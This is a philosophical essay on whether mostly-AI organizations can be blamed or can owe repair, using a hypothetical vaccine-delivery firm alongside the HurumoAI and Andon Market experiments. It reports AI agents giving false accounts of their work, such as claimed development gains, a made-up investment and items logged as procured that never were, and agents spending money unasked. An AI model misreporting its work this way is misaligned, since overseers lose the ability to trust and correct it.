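# Responsibility Without Blame: What Mostly-AI Organizations Can Owe and Who Must Deliver It

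## Mostly-AI organizations and the senses of responsibility

A mostly-AI organization is one in which AI agents fill nearly all the roles and a few humans fill the rest. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails, placing orders or changing records, without a person directing each step. Such an organization can harm people as any company can, by losing their goods, overcharging them or missing a delivery they depended on. But it is unusual in that there may be no human who did anything wrong, and it is doubtful whether blaming the organization or its software makes sense. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether groups of people can bear responsibility, and some of them distinguish the question of who deserves blame for a harm from the question of who ought to put it right, which people often run together in everyday talk.

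### A delivery firm and its spoiled vaccines

A hypothetical firm delivers medicines to clinics. Its 200 AI agents take orders, plan routes and answer customers. It also has three human members. The director can sign payments and change the firm's aims, the engineer can stop or reconfigure the agents, and the part-time bookkeeper can do none of these things.

The agents reroute a shipment of vaccines worth $900,000 bound for 40 clinics, and the vaccines spoil on the way. None of the three humans took part in the decision or foresaw it, and none was negligent. The firm holds $350,000, and its insurance pays at most $250,000. Even if all of this money goes to the clinics, they are still $300,000 short.

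The assumption that no one was negligent is a strong one. It means the director set sensible aims, the engineer tested and monitored the agents as carefully as the job required, and the bookkeeper kept the books properly. A real investigator would be slow to believe all this, since somebody has usually skipped a test or ignored a warning. The assumption is still useful because, if the engineer had been careless, everyone would focus on the engineer and might never ask what the firm itself owes.

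### Organizations of this kind in practice

Actual experiments have been smaller and messier. In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which he was the only permanent human. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the agents' roles: Kyle was co-CEO alongside Ratliff, Ash was chief technology and product officer, Megan ran sales and marketing, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate. The agents had email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts, and their main job was to build an app. Within three months they had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, which browses the web for people who are trying not to do it themselves. Tangermann, in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, points out that it is unclear how much of this depended on Ratliff.

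The failures are more instructive than the app. Ash once gave a detailed report of a 40 percent improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Once an agent had made something up, it kept the invention in its memory and later repeated it as fact. In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was made up. He also said they would assign a task and then forget they had done so. When Ratliff brought in a human intern, Megan fired her by voicemail and then messaged her on Slack as if she still worked there.

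Ratliff joked about holding an offsite, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of the credits that paid to run them. Ratliff had not asked for any of this. It was the same kind of case as the vaccine one, but with only $30 lost.

The best-documented mostly-AI firm of 2026 is probably Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The start-up Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to set up a shop there and run it profitably. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours and hired the staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes other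 Andon Labs businesses on the same pattern, in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customers and logistics. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson presents these as businesses with no human decision-makers.

The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, does not fit that description very well. A worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna recommended letting the worker go only after staff at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan notes that Andon Labs is also the formal employer of everyone who works in the shop. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's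 AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter as saying that by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and humans still had to approve whatever Luna decided.

So in both experiments a human oversees the agents, and people would look to that human first if something went badly wrong. Ratliff checked the agents' reports because he had learned not to trust them. Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal before it took effect. The invented firm is further along, because its humans no longer make the daily decisions and, by assumption, were reasonable to hand them over. Real firms may soon follow. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent it designed to run any company without human help, and opened a waiting list. Petersson told Lichtenberg that established companies should worry about rivals that "basically have no humans in them at all".

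### What makes a group an agent

Asking what the delivery firm owes assumes that the firm can act. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs, responding to new information. A group agent is an organized collective that meets these conditions in its own right, over and above its individual members.

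An organization's beliefs and goals lead to action through its decision procedure, the rules and roles that turn information and aims into decisions and tasks. The delivery firm's shipment records can serve as its beliefs, and the aims the director has set can serve as its goals. When a road closes, the agents update the records and choose another route. The firm can therefore "believe" that a van is in a certain town even if no human member has thought about the van.

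The firm would also survive the replacement of its agents. If the engineer replaced all 200 next month, the firm would still have the same contracts and unpaid bills. David Cooper argued in 1968 that human groups such as sports clubs and nations can survive changes of membership, so no particular set of individuals is necessary for them to exist. Marion Smiley discusses his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005).

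List's conditions for agency are easy to meet. List grants that even a thermostat can be read as meeting them, so calling the firm an agent doesn't settle whether it can be blamed. Still, not every mostly-AI organization meets them easily. An organization can have false beliefs and be an agent, as people can. But List requires that action *systematically* involve the agent's beliefs and goals, and 150 messages about an offsite served no goal that HurumoAI had. Andon Market looks like a better candidate because Luna managed prices, stock and deliveries for months, though its attendance policy had no effect on the worst of the lateness until humans asked about it. The delivery firm should count as an agent, provided that on ordinary days its records are accurate and its AI agents act on them.

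Some philosophers think that all such talk is a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that ascribing a belief or a feeling to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. List answers that this may be true of an unorganized group such as the industrial working class, but that an organized body such as a company can itself satisfy the conditions for agency. The delivery firm makes Quinton's position harder to hold, or at least odder, because no human member intended to reroute the shipment. If "the firm chose a new route" is shorthand for something about the members, it must be about the AI agents, and Quinton's defender then has to say whether AI agents have intentions. List's test avoids this question because it depends on how the whole organization works. It will not persuade someone who denies that any software has beliefs or goals, even in List's thin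 sense, since that person will presumably say the same of a firm that runs on software.

### Cause, blame and cost

"Who is responsible for the vaccines?" can mean several things, which are easy to confuse. In an interview with Sherwood News, for example, the agent Luna accepted the description "de facto CEO" and said that the store's success or failure "is on me". Luna is partly the cause of the result, because it chooses the stock and the prices. But it doesn't bear the losses. Andon Labs put up the money, so the missing $40,000 is the company's. It is hard to know what blaming Luna would amount to. An agent's own account of its position is also poor evidence. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News.

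*Causal responsibility*, the simplest of these notions, belongs to whatever brought about the harm. In the invented case, the firm's decision procedure produced the rerouting that spoiled the vaccines, so the firm is causally responsible. This doesn't imply criticism, since a heatwave could also be causally responsible for a spoiled shipment.

*Blameworthiness* is the main form of backward-looking responsibility, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise for something already done. Smiley observes that most philosophers who write about collective responsibility have this in mind. By stipulation, the three humans in the case are not blameworthy. The agents and the firm are blameworthy only if they have fitness for blame, the capacities an agent needs before blaming it can be appropriate. For List, these are roughly moral judgment, information and control. There is also an old worry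 that blame directed at a group will fall on its members. H. D. Lewis, who called collective responsibility barbarous in 1948, objected to blaming individuals for what others had done. The bookkeeper could neither stop the agents nor change their aims, and so would have good reason to share his objection.

If neither the agents nor the firm is fit for blame, the case may contain a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions. List illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List compares this with a freak stampede in a town centre,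 in which people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. List suggests that "gap" may be the wrong word for the stampede, because it is more like a natural disaster and nobody has escaped a judgment they deserved.

The case of the spoiled vaccines falls between those of the ferry company and the pedestrians. Like the ferry company, and unlike the pedestrians, the delivery firm is an organized body with a decision procedure. But nothing in the facts shows that the firm was sloppy, as the ferry company was. List rightly rejects the argument that the group must be responsible because holding only individuals responsible leaves gaps, and gaps are bad. There may be less blame to assign than the size of the harm leads people to expect, though the clinics' loss is the same either way.

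*Liability* is a requirement to bear a cost or sanction, with or without fault. The firm's insurer, the plainest example, will pay up to $250,000 for a harm it neither caused nor could have stopped, because it sold a policy. List notes that many jurisdictions also recognize civil and even criminal liability for corporations, in addition to that of their members. So a court might well order the firm to pay for the vaccines without anyone thinking that the firm deserves reproach. Liability settles only who bears the cost. If the 40 clinics lost equal amounts, each is out $22,500, and a clinic that got a check for the full sum would still have no vaccines and no reason to trust the next delivery.

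### Being responsible for an outcome

Those remaining needs belong to *forward-looking responsibility*. In Smiley's account, a community charges an agent with bringing about a better state of affairs, regardless of who caused the present one, and that outcome becomes the agent's business from then on. The agent decides how to achieve it and is expected to use good judgment in doing so. Smiley contrasts this with the language of moral obligation, which specifies an act the agent must perform.

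"Pay each clinic $22,500 by Friday" would be an obligation in this sense. "See to it that the 40 clinics can vaccinate their patients" would be a forward-looking responsibility. The firm could meet it by buying replacement doses, by giving the clinics money to buy their own, or by persuading another distributor to supply them. If the replacement doses got stuck in a depot, the firm would have to try something else, because ordering them would not be enough to meet the responsibility.

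Robert Goodin's version starts with the tasks to be done. In a 1998 defense of public welfare in the United States, which Smiley quotes, Goodin argued for a collective responsibility that is "forward-looking" and "task oriented". He thought some tasks fall to a collective body such as the state because that is the only realistic way, or much the most effective way, to get them done. Applied to the vaccines, this means listing the tasks (finding new doses, warning the clinics, correcting the routing) and asking who has the means to do each. It need not always be the firm, since a large distributor with spare doses in a warehouse could supply the clinics sooner. Smiley thinks this approach is sound but incomplete, because fairness and other values matter as well as the ability to help.

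The difference between a task and an outcome matters in practice for organizations full of AI agents. Ash reported development work that nobody had done. Lichtenberg recounts that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that shopped for people attending a Fortune conference, recorded items as procured when it had not procured them. If the delivery firm were responsible only for a list of tasks, its agents could mark every task complete while the clinics still had no vaccines. If it is responsible for the outcome, it has not met its responsibility until the clinics have them. Achieving an outcome also takes judgment that holds up over days or weeks, and Rock-Torcivia reports that HurumoAI's agents generally could not sustain ongoing work without constant human prompting. That was one small experiment that began in 2025, and the weakness may well not last. For now, it seems sensible to use Smiley's version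 to define what an organization is responsible for and Goodin's to determine who is able to do each part of it.

Smiley allows that we sometimes blame people who neglect their forward-looking responsibilities. If the director read 40 emails from clinics without vaccines and then went on vacation, the director would be to blame for neglecting the clinics, but still not for the spoilage.

### Repair and prevention

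Smiley counts both remedying a harm and preventing its recurrence as forward-looking responsibility, and notes that people sometimes call all of it "remedial". For the delivery firm, it is better to keep the two apart. A remedial duty is a duty to repair, compensate for or relieve a harm that has happened, and a preventive duty is a duty to stop one from happening or recurring.

The firm could remedy the clinics' loss or prevent future losses without doing both. It could pay the clinics every dollar it has and let the same agents plan tomorrow's routes as before. Or the engineer could shut down the routing agents within the hour, which would protect future shipments but not help the 40 clinics. The remedial duty, if there is one, concerns known clinics and a known loss, and the firm can eventually discharge it. The preventive duty concerns every clinic that might order from the firm and lasts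 as long as the firm makes deliveries. It also does not depend on a disaster having occurred, since the firm presumably had reason to guard against spoiled shipments before it spoiled one.

The two duties require powers that different people hold. Compensation requires the director's signature. Changing how the agents plan routes requires the engineer, and perhaps also the director if the problem lies in the aims. Both duties also draw on the same money. The firm has $350,000 of its own, and anything it spends on testing a new routing system leaves less for the clinics, which are already $300,000 short.

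All of this assumes that someone can hold the duties. Can the firm itself have a duty to repair the harm or prevent the next one, even though it may not be something anyone can fairly blame? If it can, who would carry out that duty, given that the firm can act only through 200 AI agents and three people, one of whom only keeps the books?

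## Why such an organization may be unfit for blame

The 40 clinics will probably blame the firm, as people blame companies every day. Their blame is fair only if the firm is fit for it, and philosophers disagree about what being fit for blame requires.

There are two ways to escape blame: having an excuse and being unfit for blame at all. A nurse who injects a patient from a mislabeled vial can be blamed for other things but has an excuse for this. A dog that knocks the vial off the table needs no excuse, because it isn't fit for blame. The delivery firm might be like the nurse or like the dog. If it is like the nurse, its excuse covers only this shipment, and the clinics could fairly blame it for some later one.

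### Choice, judgment and control

The leading account of when a group can be blameworthy comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, an agent can be blameworthy if it faces a choice that matters morally, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, applies this account to Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws. The company meets every condition because its cheating harmed other people, it understood the harm, and nobody forced it to cheat.

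The delivery firm faced a choice that mattered, since patients were waiting for the vaccines. It also had control, at least in the ordinary sense, because its agents could have kept to the old route.

It is harder to say whether the firm can make moral judgments. If the shipment records gave no sign that the new route would ruin the vaccines, the firm lacked evidence and has an excuse like the nurse's. A lack of understanding, however, would bear on whether the firm is fit for blame at all. An AI agent of 2026 can write a sensible paragraph about whether a courier may risk a child's vaccine to save an hour, but it may not think to consider the question at the right moment, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy suggests. List and Pettit explain a human group's capacity for moral judgment through its members, who make moral judgments in their own lives and can put them on the group's agenda.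 A routing agent could do something similar by flagging a route as too risky for patients, though people will dispute whether the flag shows any understanding.

List and Pettit hold that a company understands things because of how its internal procedures work and because outsiders can best predict its behavior by treating it as an agent. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins takes both reasons to apply to complex machines too, so she thinks List and Pettit cannot consistently deny that such machines understand things. She also considers two recent accounts of moral understanding, one that equates it with giving and following moral explanations and another that equates it with a high degree of moral knowledge. She sees no reason why either account should include companies but exclude machines.

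A sophisticated machine can meet all of List and Pettit's conditions. Collins takes it as obvious that today's machines are not blameworthy, so she infers that List and Pettit left out a condition. But List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Anyone who agrees with List has little reason to think the delivery firm is unfit for blame.

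Ordinary people may side with List too. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants short stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, whether the agent was a human or a machine. This does not show that blaming machines is fair, since people also get angry at simple tools. But it weakens any argument that starts from the premise that we don't blame machines. A further study found that the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A clinic that was angry at the routing software might therefore blame the director less.

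### Collins on feeling that one has done wrong

Collins thinks the missing condition involves feeling, and she offers three arguments. One comes from Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on "killer robots", autonomous weapons that commit war crimes. Sparrow argued that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. We can imagine damaging a machine, but it is hard to imagine it suffering. Collins says much the same about blame. On its own, this is the least convincing of the three arguments, because blame is not punishment, and a clinic can resent the firm without wanting anyone to suffer.

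Her argument from remorse is better. On several recent accounts, an important function of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. A clinic manager who writes an angry letter to the director is trying to make the director feel it. The same letter sent to a routing agent might get a prompt and fluent reply, but if the agent feels nothing, the letter has failed in its purpose.

Collins's remaining argument follows David Shoemaker, who argued in 2019 that we can forgive only those who are capable of sincere remorse, and that something is open to blame only if it is open to forgiveness. Many people would reject the second claim, because it seems possible to blame someone whom nobody could ever forgive.

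Collins calls the missing capacity *moral self-awareness*, which she first described in *I, Volkswagen* (2022). An agent has it when it can be aware, in a way that involves feeling, that "I have done wrong", "I am doing wrong" or "I will do wrong". An AI agent can write these words without having that awareness. Collins restricts her claim to machines that existed when she was writing. AI agents have since become far more capable, but better planning or moral reasoning would not satisfy her condition without feeling.

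This creates a problem for companies, which have no feelings apart from those of the people in them. Collins's solution is that a member can do the feeling for the group. On her formula, what makes a group morally self-aware is one member's awareness that "this first-personal agent" did wrong, where the phrase refers to the group. The awareness must also meet four requirements:

1. It falls within the remit of the member's role.
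2. The member has it because of that role.
3. The member has it while performing the role.
4. The member has it while adopting the group's point of view.

Collins illustrates the idea with humiliation. Suppose her university drops in the international rankings. She may not care as a private person, but she may feel humiliated as a member of staff in a workplace whose culture treats rankings as important. The university is then humiliated, and the feeling occurs in her. Her hunger, however, does not make the university hungry, because no university role requires anyone to be hungry.

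In the vaccine case, the obvious candidate is the director. The morning after the spoilage, the director opens the clinics' emails and thinks, with a sinking feeling, "We have wronged these people." Answering to customers for the firm is part of the director's job, and the director has the thought because of that job and while doing it. If the firm's aims include delivering medicines that work, the thought also reflects the firm's point of view. The firm then meets Collins's formula, or is at least clearly capable of meeting it, which is all that fitness requires. The bookkeeper could feel just as bad without making the firm aware of anything, because a bookkeeper's role doesn't normally cover shipments. But Collins allows an organization's informal culture to shape its roles, so this might be arguable in a three-person office.

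Collins considers the objection that the feeling is simply the director's. She agrees that there is only one feeling and that it occurs in a human being, but says it is only one ingredient of the group's awareness, as flour is one ingredient of a cake, and that the role and the point of view belong to the group.

A more troubling objection, at least for mostly-AI organizations, is that the formula is too easy to meet. The director alone can supply the feeling for 200 agents, and could presumably supply it for 20,000. If an AI agent replaced the director, the firm could stop being fit for blame, even though it would plan its routes exactly as before. Collins's formula also does not require the human who feels the wrong to be connected to the decision that caused it.

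### Storrs-Fox on reaching the decision

David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), thinks that connection is needed. Storrs-Fox starts from moral understanding rather than feeling. A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying but not guilty, because dogs cannot understand moral matters. Many philosophers believe that current AI systems can't either. A company with human staff can, because its people can recognize that it was wrong to cut corners, and it can respond, for example by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.

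Replacing most of the staff with AI agents would not necessarily remove this moral grasp, since the remaining humans could still supply it. But Storrs-Fox adds that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it was able to apply its moral grasp to that action. For a mixed group of humans and AI agents, this means that humans must play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

The rerouting seems to fail this test. The delivery firm's moral understanding came from three people, none of whom took part in the decision or foresaw it. The director could have understood that vaccines matter more than a saved hour, but nothing in the firm's procedure brought the choice to the director before the van turned off. On this view, the firm is not culpable for the spoilage, however much the director regrets it.

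The verdict isn't certain, because Storrs-Fox has not specified which roles humans must fill. The director set the firm's aims and the engineer tested the agents, and those roles might be enough. The engineer could also have stopped the agents, but being able to stop a decision means little if one doesn't know about it. If the firm had required the engineer's approval for any change to a refrigerated shipment worth over $100,000, it would be much easier to say that the firm could have applied its moral understanding to the decision.

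The test also gives different results for different actions by the same organization. Before Andon Market dismissed its clerk, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, so the business could apply human moral judgment to it. It is less clear that the business could do so for a price that Luna set alone.

A firm has an awkward incentive to move its humans further from its decisions, because doing so could make it less culpable. Mostly-AI organizations are moving in that direction anyway. Storrs-Fox treats this incentive as a reason for regulators and corporate leaders to keep humans in the right places. This matters because sometimes only the group can bear the full blame. The British state and the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients, and Storrs-Fox thinks each individual involved may have been only slightly culpable. In the vaccine case,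 the individuals are assumed not to be culpable at all.

Storrs-Fox and Collins also disagree about what better technology would change. If AI agents came to understand moral matters, the firm could meet Storrs-Fox's condition without any human involved at the routing desk. Today's agents may already have some of this understanding, and whether they do depends partly on how they behave, but no amount of good behavior would settle whether they feel remorse.

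### Whether guilt has to be felt

Functionalists think the feeling was never needed. They identify a mental state by its role, including its causes and effects. *Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) applies this approach to guilt. A guilty person believes that they are to blame for something and keeps their attention on it. They accept criticism, bear the cost of compensating the victims and try to change, at least partly because of what they did and not just because contrition looks good. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have states that serve every function moral agency requires of guilt. They call these states "moral equivalents" and leave open whether they count as guilt in the full sense.

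Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a quick internal investigation suggests the accusation may be true. The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands managers, hires a consultant to find the causes, gives money to environmental groups and begins the long process of dealing with the pollution. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme had done nothing wrong. Over time, cautious habits spread through the workforce and become normal.

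But guilt hurts, and indignant people often want it to hurt. Björnsson and Hess answer that in a company in Acme's state, new values clash with old plans and habits, and this disrupts the company in a way it is motivated to avoid. They think this disruption can satisfy indignation as well as pain can. They say the skeptic must then explain what the feeling contributes that is essential.

The delivery firm might do something similar. Its agents could record that the firm is responsible, share that record with all 200 of them, stop rerouting refrigerated goods and set money aside for the clinics. If they were still following the new practice six months later, when nobody was checking, the firm would have something close to a moral equivalent of guilt, whether or not the director felt anything.

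A mostly-AI firm might also fail to meet the functionalist conditions for guilt. An organization with a memory as poor as HurumoAI's could not keep its attention on anything it had done. And if the agents paid the clinics only because they were instructed to retain customers, their apparent guilt would be fake. Acme also gets a good deal of help from its staff, who tell it which reactions are appropriate. Some of them have an especially good practical understanding of guilt. A mostly-AI firm would have to get this help from three people or from its software. So functionalism doesn't guarantee that the firm is fit for blame, but it makes the firm's fitness something an investigator could check.

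Some readers will find the functional equivalent inadequate. Piovarchy discusses the philosopher Thompson's argument that when we blame people, we want them to care, not just to act as though they did. Caring is directed at a person, and Thompson thinks that groups can only have attitudes to propositions, such as "we broke a rule". Piovarchy replies that people's anger at companies does subside when the companies apologize, try to repair the relationship and signal that they won't do it again. That seems true of customers, but it is less clear that it answers Collins, because customers who calm down may simply have got what they needed.

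### Blaming a group for what it cannot consider

The views so far all assume that lacking a moral capacity frees an agent from blame. Piovarchy thinks that for some groups it does the opposite.

Suppose that the founders of ACME Co. write its constitution so that it cannot consider environmental reasons when these would reduce profits. ACME then destroys rainforest, pollutes groundwater and bribes officials. By List and Pettit's conditions, ACME seems to have an excuse, since it lacks the capacity to judge or choose the better option. Yet a villager with poisoned water would hardly stop blaming ACME on learning about its constitution. ACME's inability to count the villager's suffering as a reason makes things worse. Piovarchy compares ACME with Wonka Co., which does seem to have an excuse for poisoning a river, because it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check.

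Piovarchy explains the difference through *attributionism*, the view that we blame agents for the objectionable judgments their actions express. ACME knows that its waste harms people and treats this as no reason to stop. That judgment is insulting to the villagers even if ACME could not have judged otherwise. On this view blame is a form of protest, so it can make sense without producing remorse, as when people blame the dead.

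Not everyone will share the intuition, as Piovarchy admits. One can say that the villager's anger belongs with the founders who wrote the constitution. One can also trace ACME's blame back to an earlier time when it could have avoided becoming incapable. Piovarchy objects that tracing mistakes what we blame ACME for, because the villager is angry about the water, not about some past failure to stay sensitive to reasons. The appeal to the founders is harder to dismiss, at least for mostly-AI organizations. Somebody chose ACME's blind spot, but if one arose among 200 AI agents without anyone choosing it, many people would probably feel less inclined to blame the organization for it.

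The delivery firm looks more like Wonka than ACME. The director set sensible aims, so presumably the firm counts spoiled medicine as bad, and its agents did not foresee this spoilage. If the logs showed that the agents had predicted it and given it no weight because the van would arrive sooner, Piovarchy could blame the firm without finding a guilty human. As the case stands, the firm would be fit for blame but innocent. But Piovarchy excludes groups whose decisions are too haphazard from "the agency and responsibility game", and HurumoAI might sometimes be such a group.

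### Dividing the blame among individuals

If the firm is unfit for blame, a natural thought is to divide the blame among everyone involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem to the effect that this can be impossible. They model humans and AI agents as a network in which one member's output can influence another's, and they give each member a numerical share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They then require four things of the shares:

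- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share is no larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The requirements can conflict in feedback loops that contain both humans and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent on how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve and on how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores and call the lowest product in any such loop Λ. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can total at most *n*(1 −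 Λ). Completeness requires them to total 1, so the requirements conflict whenever Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, the "accountability horizon".

For a loop of three, the threshold for Λ is about 0.67. In one example, a group of traders and trading agents has a Λ of 0.621, so the shares can add up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can add up to only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A separate limit applies to the humans' combined share. With a Λ of 0.9, three humans could bear at most 30 percent between them.

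The result depends on the model's assumptions that each AI agent's behavior is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and a policy of its own, that a member can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it affects that outcome, and that every feedback loop settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated networks, which checks that the mathematics behaves as described but provides no evidence about real companies.

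The theorem depends mainly on the foreseeability bound, which is not very plausible as an account of blame. A drunk driver who kills someone could have foreseen only a small chance of it on that trip, yet we don't think the driver bears only a small share of the responsibility. The limit of 1 − Λ also looks doubtful, because a nearly certain outcome is easy to foresee, however little one knows about what the agents believe. So the theorem is better treated as a precise statement of a worry than as a proof that blame must go missing.

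The impossibility theorem may not apply to the vaccines, because it needs a loop with a human in it and the AI agents rerouted the shipment among themselves. The engineer's monitoring might form such a loop over several weeks, but not within the decision that spoiled the vaccines. A full set of shares would not be much comfort to the clinics either, because the shares are divided among both humans and AI agents, and most of the blame could fall on software that may be no fitter for it than the firm is. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the *collective* to have caused the outcome, but then the question is again whether anyone can fairly blame the firm.

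There is a serious possibility that the firm is unfit for blame, though none of these arguments establishes it. The views disagree about what the firm would lack. For List and Pettit, it would be the understanding needed for moral judgment. For Collins, it would be felt awareness of wrongdoing, which this firm has as long as someone like the director is there to supply it. On Storrs-Fox's view, the firm understands morality but could not apply that understanding to the rerouting. Björnsson and Hess would look for a lasting response to its own wrongs that wasn't merely strategic, and Piovarchy would look for judgments stable enough to protest against. The engineer could supply some of these by rewriting the approval rules or fixing the agents' memory. Whether the firm needs any of them to have duties to the clinics is a separate question.

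## Whether an agent that cannot be blamed can have duties

Nobody thinks that a heatwave owes the clinics new vaccines. If the delivery firm is no fitter for blame than the weather, it may seem to owe them nothing either. But there is an argument that the firm could have duties all the same:

1. An agent can have a duty only if it can make decisions and act on moral reasons.
2. A decision procedure can give an organization that ability.
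3. Fitness for blame requires something more.
4. So an organization can have duties and still be unfit for blame.

The argument's first premise says that an agent must be able to decide and act on moral reasons to have duties, but the conclusion follows only if that ability is also sufficient. If having duties also required the capacity for remorse, the first three premises could all be true and the conclusion false. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether having duties requires anything beyond that ability.

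Most parts of the argument come from Collins, who treats moral agency as a set of abilities and allows that an agent might have some without the others. She thinks a functional account, which looks only at how an organization's internal mechanisms work, is probably adequate for some of these abilities, such as bearing duties. She denies that it is adequate for blameworthiness, which she thinks also requires moral self-awareness.

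Collins explains why she expects duty and blameworthiness to separate in *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of her book *Group Duties*. An agent considers its duties when it decides what to do next, whereas others judge whether it is blameworthy for what it has already done. If the clinics are due to run out of doses on Monday, the firm's duty to resupply them can shape its decisions over the weekend, whatever anyone concludes about the rerouting. Collins infers only that it is an open question whether duty and blameworthiness go together. She is right to claim no more than that, because two things can have different uses and still require the same capacities.

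Marion Smiley goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks that because the point of forward-looking responsibility is to distribute moral labor, it requires only a purposeful agent that can act in the world and take responsibility for making things happen, not a collective mind. Whether this condition avoids blame depends on what "take responsibility" means. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) hold in *Responsibility beyond Control* that part of becoming a moral agent is coming to see oneself as a proper target of praise and blame. If taking responsibility involves this too, Smiley's condition still depends on blame. If it only means accepting a task and following it through, even a file-backup program takes responsibility. Smiley's claim helps the argument on an intermediate reading, where the agent pursues an outcome because of the reasons that make it matter.

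On Collins's account, the director's feelings can make the delivery firm fit for blame, so the firm isn't an ideal test case. Suppose instead that AI agents take over the three humans' roles and powers, and that none of these agents feels anything. This all-AI firm is unfit for blame on Collins's account, so the four-step argument has to work for it.

### Acting on moral reasons

An agent can do what a duty requires by accident. If a truck breaks down outside a clinic and the driver unloads the vaccines there to lighten it, the clinic gets its doses, but the driver hasn't fulfilled a duty to deliver them. Collins's case for the first premise starts from this distinction. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, lays it out in steps:

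- An agent that fulfils a duty, and doesn't merely act in line with it, deserves moral praise.
- It deserves praise only if the psychological explanation of what it did accords with the moral justification for doing it.
- An agent's action has that kind of explanation only if the agent has made a decision.
- An agent that has any duties must be able to fulfil a duty.

It follows that an agent with duties must be able to make decisions.

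The step about praise is a problem for anyone who wants to defend duties without blame. If only agents that can deserve praise have duties, and if praise and blame require the same capacities, then the all-AI firm has no duties. Collins has grouped praiseworthiness and blameworthiness together as "moral worth". Björnsson suggests removing the step, though for a different reason. He thinks it adds little to the argument, because fulfilling a duty already means acting in a way whose explanation accords with its justification. The case for duties without blame probably depends on this change.

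Björnsson himself challenges the step about decisions. He imagines Fara, a destitute woman who finds a stranger's wallet on the seat next to her. She never considers keeping it, and she goes to some trouble to return it. She refrains from taking the money for the right reasons, but in the ordinary sense she never decides to refrain. Counting unconscious, automatic processes as decisions could preserve the step, but then a crowd could decide things too. In another of Björnsson's examples, strangers on a beach rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, each coordinating with the people nearby, without committing themselves to a procedure. Speed doesn't distinguish organized groups from crowds, since some parliamentary procedures take years and the people on the beach may take seconds.

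Collins replied that her premise is weaker than Björnsson supposes. An agent with duties must be able to make some decision in the light of some duty, but it need not make one every time it does the right thing. Fara's honesty may come from earlier decisions about what sort of person to be. If it doesn't, we can admire her for leaving the wallet alone, but we shouldn't praise her for it. In the beach case, Collins thinks a decision must guide what the same agent does afterwards and fit its other beliefs and aims. A crowd has no beliefs or aims of its own for a decision to fit.

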